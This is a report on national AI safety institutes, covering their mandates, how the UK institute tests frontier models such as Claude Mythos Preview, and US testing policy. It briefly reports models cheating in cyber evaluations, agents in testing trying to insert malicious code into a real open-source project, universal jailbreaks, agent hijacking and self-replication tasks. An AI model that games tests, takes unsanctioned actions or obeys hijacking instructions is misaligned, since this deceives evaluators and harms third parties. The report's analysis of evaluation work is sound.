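# What national AI safety institutes should do: frontier testing, effects after release, and the needs of the Global South

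## What AI safety institutes are and how they spread

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence, usually without any power to regulate it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of such bodies. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, by November 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Union's equivalent, the AI Office, is a regulator. The first institutes gave governments their own technical staff who could find out what the newest AI models can do. Governments and researchers disagree about how much more the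 institutes should do.

Most of the early work concerned frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. As the technology advances, a model can drop out of this category within a year or two. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing such a model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the usual subjects of these tests: help with cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, and how well the safeguards hold. Ideally, a pass or a fail triggers an action agreed beforehand.

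In a post-deployment study, researchers measure how people use a released AI system and how it affects them and institutions such as schools, clinics and offices. Such studies and pre-release testing cannot replace each other. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out in slides on responding to AI incidents that evaluators who test before release have to set their assumptions in advance, while a system's behaviour in operation also depends on real users, real data and the other software around it. Official usage can blur the difference, because "post-deployment" can also refer to retesting a released model rather than studying its effects, such as whether pupils who use it learn more. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the US centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover "post-deployment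 assessments" as well as testing before release, but the stated aim is to understand advanced capabilities and strengthen security.

### From Bletchley to an international network

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, with around £100 million in funding. The last change came at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The participating governments signed a declaration that located "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrower systems, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity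 and biotechnology, and about the possibility that frontier systems would amplify disinformation. That passage does not mention jobs, schooling or the quality of medical advice, and the institutes that grew out of the summit kept the same emphasis.

Other governments followed within months. The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD. Japan, which had led the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI governance the year before, set up an institute in February. In May, Singapore gave the role of safety institute to an existing research centre.

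At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (published by the UK government, 2024). They declared a shared ambition to build an international network of "key partners". The steps they had in mind went beyond testing before release and included sharing information about models, creating evaluations jointly, and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents.

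The network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had joined the statement at Seoul but did not become separate members, while Kenya had not taken part in the statement and did. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities:

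- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common practices for testing, including joint exercises;
- shared approaches to interpreting test results;
- inclusion of countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development".

The members met again in Paris, Vancouver and San Diego during 2025. At the San Diego meeting, in December, they removed "safety" from the group's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Officials attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Measurement could include effects on people, but the press release defines the task as "measuring and evaluating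 the capabilities of advanced AI", which is closer to laboratory testing than to studying how AI affects people in settings such as classrooms.

The members' output since then fits that description. They met in India in February 2026 and again in Seoul in July. By the Seoul meeting they had just completed their first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is a manual for outside evaluators, with advice on defining a test's purpose, keeping results comparable, getting a model's best performance and keeping proper logs. Papers by individual members were slightly broader in scope. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions instead of the model alone. The French institute wrote about testing on small budgets, and advised evaluators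 to settle first which decision a test is meant to inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

Kenya is the only African member, and Latin America has none. Much of the argument over the institutes' purpose therefore concerns the "Global South", a loose political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The label does not follow the equator, since it includes India, which lies entirely in the northern hemisphere, and excludes Australia. The countries it covers also differ greatly in wealth and technical capacity. India has a large software industry and hosted the global AI summit in 2026, whereas many small states have few specialists and little computing power. Singapore belongs to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations, but has a higher income per head than Britain. Anyone who proposes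 an institute for "the Global South" therefore has to say which countries they mean.

### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo, Fort and Guest group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical organisations inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The researchers argue that each of these features had practical advantages.

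Government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access to leading models, since companies that refused might face stricter rules later. It also made it easier to get sensitive information from other agencies. Their technical focus helped with recruitment. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, known for his work on making AI systems safer by having them debate each other. A narrow mandate kept the institutes small and quick. The argument for this narrow focus is that sectoral agencies are better placed to deal with AI in their own fields, while the most advanced models change fast enough to justify a dedicated body. Because the institutes had no regulatory power, they avoided the procedures and political fights that come with it.

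Araujo and colleagues group the institutes' work into three functions. Research is mostly empirical study of what models can do and how to make them safer. Standards work turns the findings into guidelines and protocols for industry and government. Cooperation covers links with companies, universities and other states. Evaluation is part of all three, because test results inform research, supply benchmarks for standards and give officials from different countries concrete results to compare.

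The division of labour was already uneven in 2024. Only the UK had published substantial work on evaluations. The US had detailed plans, and Japan had announced that it would do no research and development itself and would rely on partners' results. Critics had also begun to complain that the institutes were too specialised and neglected fairness, bias and national competitiveness, that they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, and that closeness to industry might compromise their impartiality. A narrow mandate had also been claimed as an advantage, and much of the later debate is about whether its benefits outweigh the drawbacks of over-specialisation.

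The typology dates from October 2024 and was presented as a simplified snapshot. Japan has since moved away from it. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute announces plans to build its own evaluation capacity, including for the misuse of frontier models, and cites a December 2025 cabinet plan to roughly double the institute's staff.

### Five types of institution in 2026

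By 2026 governments had found at least five different homes for this work.

| Body | Form | Main task | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Directorate of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests frontier models and researches their risks | None to regulate; negotiates access with developers |
| US centre | Part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department | Evaluates national security risks and supports voluntary standards | None to regulate; makes voluntary agreements |
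| Japan AI Safety Institute | Coordinating office for 12 ministries and agencies | Writes evaluation guides and supports standards | None to regulate; advises government |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University-hosted centre working with a state agency | Tests models across languages and studies social effects | Research role; the state agency develops policy |
| EU AI Office | Regulator with an AI safety unit | Enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models | Can demand information and access, order corrections and impose fines |

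These bodies differ most in their powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models and enforce the law against them. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that withholds a model from evaluators can also face a legal order. The US centre has no comparable powers and needs developers' consent to access their models. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its evaluations concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity,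 and chemical weapons".

Japan's arrangement involves many ministries, which makes it slower to respond. A presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations, including the research institute RIKEN, with a secretariat in a public technology agency, the IPA. In its status report, the institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and says that its layered governance and its partners' differing rules on information make a prompt response difficult. It also defines safety more broadly than the Bletchley signatories did in their passage on the frontier. Its definition includes fairness, privacy and transparency, and its risks include psychological and economic harm.

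Of the five institutes, Singapore's has the most explicit interest in how AI affects its users. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes studies of emotional dependency and "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking, alongside technical tests in several languages. Nanyang Technological University hosts the centre, which has had a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars since October 2022, more than a year before the Bletchley summit.

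The institutes differ in size as much as in form. The Japanese status report gives approximate staff numbers of 200 for the UK institute, 60 for the US centre and 30 for Japan's own. It also gives 60 for the EU AI Office, which is hard to reconcile with other counts. The European Commission reports more than 125 employees across six units, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* provides the figure most comparable to a safety institute's staff, the 40 who work on safety. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. The UK institute is the most familiar model but an unusually expensive one, so a government that copies its mandate without its resources should expect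 a different kind of body.

Araujo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a second wave of institutes, focused more on innovation and the benefits of AI, might appeal to developing countries. They pointed to India, where the discussion centred on health, education and agriculture. Since then, the debate over what an institute should do has settled around four views. Some hold that it should concentrate on frontier models, because these pose the gravest dangers and few other public bodies have the skill to examine them. Others want it to study AI after release as well, because many harms and benefits appear only once people use a system. A third group wants institutes in the Global South to be designed differently, starting from local languages, local uses and the public services that AI might improve or damage. A fourth group doubts the need for separate national institutes and would have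 many countries share one, or leave the work to existing universities and agencies.

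## The UK institute: its scope and how it tests models

The British government set up the UK institute to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". According to *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the institute was to develop the "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding the risks of advanced AI and enabling its governance. "Sociotechnical" covers technology together with the people and organisations that use it. The founding aim put few limits on subject matter, since either a new cyberweapon or a sudden change in how schools or hospitals work could surprise a government.

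In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. They wanted a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a briefing from the trade association techUK. In a statement to Parliament later that month (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, linked the institute's work to national security and to protecting citizens from crime.

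The new name changed the emphasis more than the range of subjects. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which dates from May 2025, staff divide their work on risks into six domains:

- cyber misuse, or the use of AI to attack computer systems;
- dual-use science, or scientific skill that can serve both research and weapons;
- criminal misuse, such as fraud and impersonation;
- autonomous systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight;
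- societal resilience, or risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and society;
- human influence, or the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

Societal resilience and human influence both concern how AI affects people and institutions. The institute described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, so it was adding social research in the same year it became a "security" body. None of the six domains is devoted to bias or discrimination, which critics had wanted the first institutes to study.

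Staff decide what belongs on the agenda by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced capabilities make it notably worse, and whether a government research body is the right place to develop solutions. These criteria also affect the social research. The risks under societal resilience include overreliance on AI, upheaval in the labour market, and danger to health from unreliable outputs, and the institute wants to track all of them on a national scale. The criteria would usually exclude narrower questions, such as whether a particular hospital's AI tool helps its patients.

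The institute's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) compares them to a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counts more than 100 technical staff in its annual report for 2025–26. Japan's status report gives a figure of about 200, which presumably includes non-technical staff. DSIT's annual report (2026) also puts the institute's funding at £240 million within a four-year research budget that began in April 2026, an average of £60 million a year.

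### One evaluation, step by step

The testing of Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good example of the institute's method. The institute tested the model before deployment and published the cyber results under the model's name. It published nothing about some steps of its work on this model, but its general reports describe how it usually carries them out.

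Developers take part in testing by choice, so a test begins with an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan described testing before and after release as a "voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". DSIT reports that the institute has secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. Some arrangements cover more than testing. The partnership with Microsoft that the institute announced in May 2026, for example, includes research on societal resilience.

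The developer then gives evaluators access to the model, usually through an application programming interface (API). Evaluators send requests and receive answers while the model stays on the company's computers. They test a "checkpoint", a saved version of a model that its developer may still be changing. The appendix to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that staff sometimes get a checkpoint before the public does, or one with different safeguards. They often lack permission to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). A determined attacker who obtained the model could fine-tune it, which is one reason the institute may underestimate what a model can do.

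Before testing, staff have to decide which abilities matter. In cybersecurity, they work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, to describe scenarios in which AI could cause serious harm. They then work out which capabilities a model would need in each scenario, and how much expertise an attacker would need to use them. This is meant to connect test scores to dangers outside the laboratory. Other teams cover chemistry and biology, and the skills that would let a model act autonomously.

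The first tests are automatic, because evaluators can run them quickly on any new model. The institute has two private question sets, one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Specialists, mostly with PhDs, scored only 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. For cybersecurity, the institute uses "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

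Automatic tests tend to underestimate what a model can do at its best, since a skilled attacker would coax and correct it. The institute therefore uses "expert probing", in which teams of cyber and AI specialists try to get as much useful help from the model as they can and measure how little human input it needs to finish a task. This takes far more staff time than a question set, but it is closer to how a capable attacker would use the model.

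Agent tasks test whether a model can carry out a long operation on its own. The institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take a human about 20 hours by the institute's estimate. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems, so the test provides little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

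Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint of the same model. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck. Still, finding no dangerous capability in one checkpoint doesn't guarantee the same result for the next, and developers keep changing their models after evaluators have finished.

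Such tests carry their own risks. In summer 2026, agents undergoing routine cyber testing tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026).

A separate set of tests covers safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Staff pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. By the time of the trends report, they had found one for every system tested, so the useful measure is how much work a jailbreak takes. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the protections against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. A novice would presumably need much longer. But biological misuse is among the best-defended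 areas, and the institute found much weaker protection in others. The test also measures whether the model complies, not whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could follow it.

The institute tells the developer what it found, including any dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and recommends ways to reduce the risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, another parliamentary answer, Narayan (2026) referred to "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" that the institute's testing had identified. Officials elsewhere in the British government, in the US government and in national security agencies also receive results. The developer then decides what happens to the model.

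The institute publishes only some of its test results. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that for its first two years the institute shared results mainly with government and AI companies. The trends report combines results from many models without naming them, and staff withhold the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse. In late 2024, however, the institute and its US counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in 2026 the institute published cyber results for several named models. The Mythos Preview post has nothing on chemistry or biology. Secrecy is easiest to justify in those subjects, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the work.

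Even the published scores can be too low or too high. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), so an attacker who could pay for more might get further. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell whether well-defended ones were at risk. Cheating can also inflate scores, and staff found models cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 entry in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

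### Inspect, the testing software

Much of this work runs on Inspect, a software framework that the institute wrote for its own use and released as open source in April 2024. The evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect handles the rest, including conversations over several turns, the model's use of tools such as a web browser, and grading by a second AI model when there is no fixed answer. With a shared framework, teams don't each have to write their own, and results are easier to reproduce because two groups can run the same test in the same way on different models.

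The institute has continued to add to Inspect. In November 2024 it released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. Later additions include Inspect Cyber, for building cybersecurity tasks, and Inspect Scout, for searching the long records that AI agents produce. In June 2026 it also began publishing parts of the wider research software behind its evaluations.

DSIT calls Inspect "an international reference point for AI evaluations", but this is the department's own assessment, made without giving a count of users. Even so, Inspect has practical value for other countries because a new institute can start with free software and existing tests. It still needs people who can run them, money for computing, and access to the models.

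### What the tests have found

The institute tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, and the trends report is its first public summary of the results. Ministers published it to "cut through hype and misinformation", according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report's main findings describe fast improvement in every area the institute tests.

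| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Simplified versions of the steps an AI would need to copy itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below human experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above them in 2025 |
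| Expert time to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The biology figure is relative. Since the experts scored 38%, a score 60% higher is about 61%.

Most of these results measure what a model can do by itself. In a "human uplift study", the institute measures how much a model helps a person, which is closer to the real danger. People without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of producing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher in the group with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Written instructions are still some way from a finished experiment. The institute also says that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but it gives no figures.

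Parts of the report went out of date within months. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The estimates are rough, because staff had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, and only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tasks can no longer be used to measure how much better the next model is. An institute that tests frontier models has to keep replacing its tests, which takes staff time that might otherwise go to new subjects.

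DSIT's annual report contains less evidence of results. It lists the number of models tested, the access agreements, the growth in technical staff, Inspect and the trends report, but these are activities or products and don't show whether the institute has made anyone safer. The department does track an indicator for "technology you can trust", the policy goal that covers the institute, but it is the share of adults who say they have encountered potentially harmful content online. The safeguard tests are perhaps the best public evidence of an effect, since developers can fix the weaknesses that staff report. But companies were also adding protections on their own, and the published figures cannot separate the two causes.

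### Work beyond frontier testing

The institute already studies how people use AI after release. In a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Staff also monitored an online forum for users of Character.AI, which offers AI companions. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. These posts show that some people depend heavily on such products, but they cannot show how common this is, because people in distress are more likely to post.

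Another study surveyed nearly 2,500 voters about the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the vote, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters. The institute has also run large experiments on political persuasion and on whether chatbots mislead voters. In finance, it examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to outside services, and found that newly published tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. In 2026 it extended this approach to 177,000 agent tools across the economy. That year it also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks.

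The institute also funds outside research. In April 2025 it announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, for work on "systemic safety", which concerns the systems and institutions where AI is introduced. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, had £27 million from the institute and its partners and supported 60 projects. The institute's resilience work includes joint guidance with the NCSC on using AI to defend computer systems. The post on Mythos Preview ends with practical advice for organisations, such as installing security updates regularly and controlling who has access.

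Official documents give a rough idea of how much of the institute's effort goes into social effects. Two of the six risk domains in the research agenda concern these effects, but the agenda also covers general evaluation methods and a large programme on technical solutions, so their share of the whole is well below a third. One of the six main chapters in the trends report is about societal impacts. The share is lower on the institute's blog, where eight of the 74 posts between January 2025 and 26 October 2026 are mainly about how people use AI, how it influences them or how society can adapt. Including two posts about partnerships with a social component and one on child sexual abuse material brings the total to 11.

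These counts suggest that between a tenth and a sixth of the published work concerns social effects. The share of staff and money could be smaller, because the AI Security Institute can publish a survey in full but has to hold back much of its work on weapons. The institute therefore does more than test frontier models, but testing and technical safety research make up most of its published output. Its social research relies mainly on surveys, usage data and studies in controlled settings. In its research agenda, the institute describes its work on human influence as primarily "lab-based". For societal resilience, it plans to combine quantitative data on how people and organisations use AI with interviews, case studies and field observation.

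### What the institute cannot do

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, or to delay or stop a release. If a developer refuses access, staff can only negotiate. If they find a serious danger, they can tell the developer, ministers and security agencies, but they cannot order a fix. The institute also helps write standards and protocols, but it has no power to make them binding.

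Labour politicians had promised stronger rules. In February 2024, while the party was still in opposition, Peter Kyle said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their test data and to tell the government when they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's briefing *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Labour won the election that July. A year later, an MP asked whether the government would make pre-deployment testing mandatory, and the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that it would bring forward AI legislation.

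The government's programme for the parliamentary session that opened on 13 May 2026 included no such bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The institute therefore still needs companies' consent to test their models before deployment. It can download and test open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro without permission, but only once they are public.

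## The US centre: its scope and its changes of name and task

The US centre has no more power over developers than the UK institute, but it is in a different part of government. It belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, which specialises in measurement and voluntary technical guidelines. That makes NIST a suitable home for an office that tests models and advises others on testing. The centre has stayed there since 2023, while its name, official purpose and leadership have all changed, mostly by decision of the president or the commerce secretary.

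### The US AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that required NIST to write guidelines for testing AI systems. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London two days later. Congress passed no law to create the institute or define its task.

The institute's official task was broad. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes work on "risk-based mitigation guidelines and safety mechanisms" for the design, development, deployment, use and governance of advanced AI. That could have included studies of how AI affects schools or hospitals, but the institute's main guideline advised developers on managing the risk that someone would deliberately use their models to cause harm. Staff issued its first draft in July 2024 and its second in January 2025.

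The institute relied on voluntary agreements for testing. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), an online reference page. These gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. The joint evaluations with the UK institute followed within months. The evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

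Security was central to the institute's work well before the government dropped "safety" from its name. In October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. The memorandum's list of risks included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Trump administration later described the centre's role in much the same words.

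### CAISI: standards, security and foreign models

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived, but its future was unclear for more than four months, and it was absent from the Paris AI summit in February. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on an early draft of a press release that renamed the body but kept its responsibilities largely the same. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which omitted the word "safety".

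Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the previous approach. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had said a week earlier that companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked, and added, "we're not going to regulate it". The institute had never regulated anything, so he was promising to leave its powers unchanged. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the institute, saw more continuity. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a description of the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

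The group was right about the testing. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements, the evaluations of dangerous capabilities and the work on guidelines. But its task list also had a strong element of international competition. NIST still publishes the list, with "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to have "AI". Staff are to:

- compare American systems with those of "adversaries", and track how widely people adopt foreign ones;
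- look for security weaknesses in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, and for "malign foreign influence";
- represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments;
- help ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

The first two are research tasks, while the others belong to trade policy. An office that has to promote American technology abroad and also compare it with Chinese technology has a stake in the result. Its findings could still be correct, but outsiders have more reason to want the methods and data.

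CAISI's guidelines were mainly about how to measure AI systems. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft about making such tests valid, transparent and reproducible. A companion document covered the statistics of evaluation results. The audience had shifted somewhat since the misuse guideline, from developers managing a risk to evaluators running tests.

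Some of the centre's work concerned AI systems in use. NIST lists a report, based on workshops and a literature review, on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. The centre also agreed to support the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, with evaluations to help agencies choose AI products. These evaluations don't show whether the products improve the agencies' work, which would take a post-deployment study.

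### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre's best-known evaluation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for evaluations of Chinese models, and NIST published this one on 30 September 2025. Staff tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that the centre had built with universities and other federal agencies.

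Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance in subjects such as software engineering, cybersecurity, science and mathematics, and staff also compared what it cost to reach a given score. To test security, they measured "agent hijacking", which is how often an AI agent doing an ordinary task for its user obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. They also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. Another benchmark measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that the centre classed as Chinese Communist Party narratives.

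| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| How capable were the models? | The best American model led on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| What did they cost to use? | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model, for similar performance |
| Could attackers hijack agents? | Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those on the American frontier models |
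| Did a common jailbreak work? | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, the American models with 8% |
| Did they repeat party narratives? | The DeepSeek models did so four times as often |

The jailbreaking result is the most striking because the gap is far too wide to come from small differences in the choice of questions. The hijacking ratio is harder to interpret without the underlying rates, since 12 times a very low rate may still be low. The cost comparison uses a single American model, and a buyer with other needs might find a different one cheaper. The jailbreaking and hijacking results matter to any company or government that builds services on these models, including the many in developing countries that choose open-weight models because they are free to download.

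The evaluation also found that downloads of DeepSeek models on model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. This figure is evidence of adoption after release, but it doesn't show what people did with the models or whether the weaknesses staff had found harmed users.

The centre has since tested other open-weight Chinese models, which it can do without an agreement. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. For closed American models, it depends on its voluntary agreements, which give its staff access but don't give the public any results.

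### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump set up a separate process for testing models' hacking abilities by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials a deadline for a voluntary testing framework. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, they met it by early August. A few weeks earlier, rogue AI agents had broken into real companies.

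The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order is meant to work. A small group of national security officials builds classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and sets a classified threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". If its developer is taking part, the government then asks for up to 30 days' access before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", which get it early and include companies that run critical infrastructure.

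The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The centre's task list, by contrast, gives it the lead on *unclassified* evaluations. Trump therefore gave an intelligence agency the decisive role in one of the centre's main subjects without needing a vote in Congress.

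There is a good argument for some secrecy. Detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the government has kept much more than the test questions secret. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process were confidential. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

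The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for more information, as Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

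The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, so that the tests can be checked without being published. The government would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies concerned, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since no public criteria exist. It acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and resources. The added time could matter when the government has a model for 30 days at most, although the assessors could examine the benchmarks in advance.

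### A third name and fewer published results

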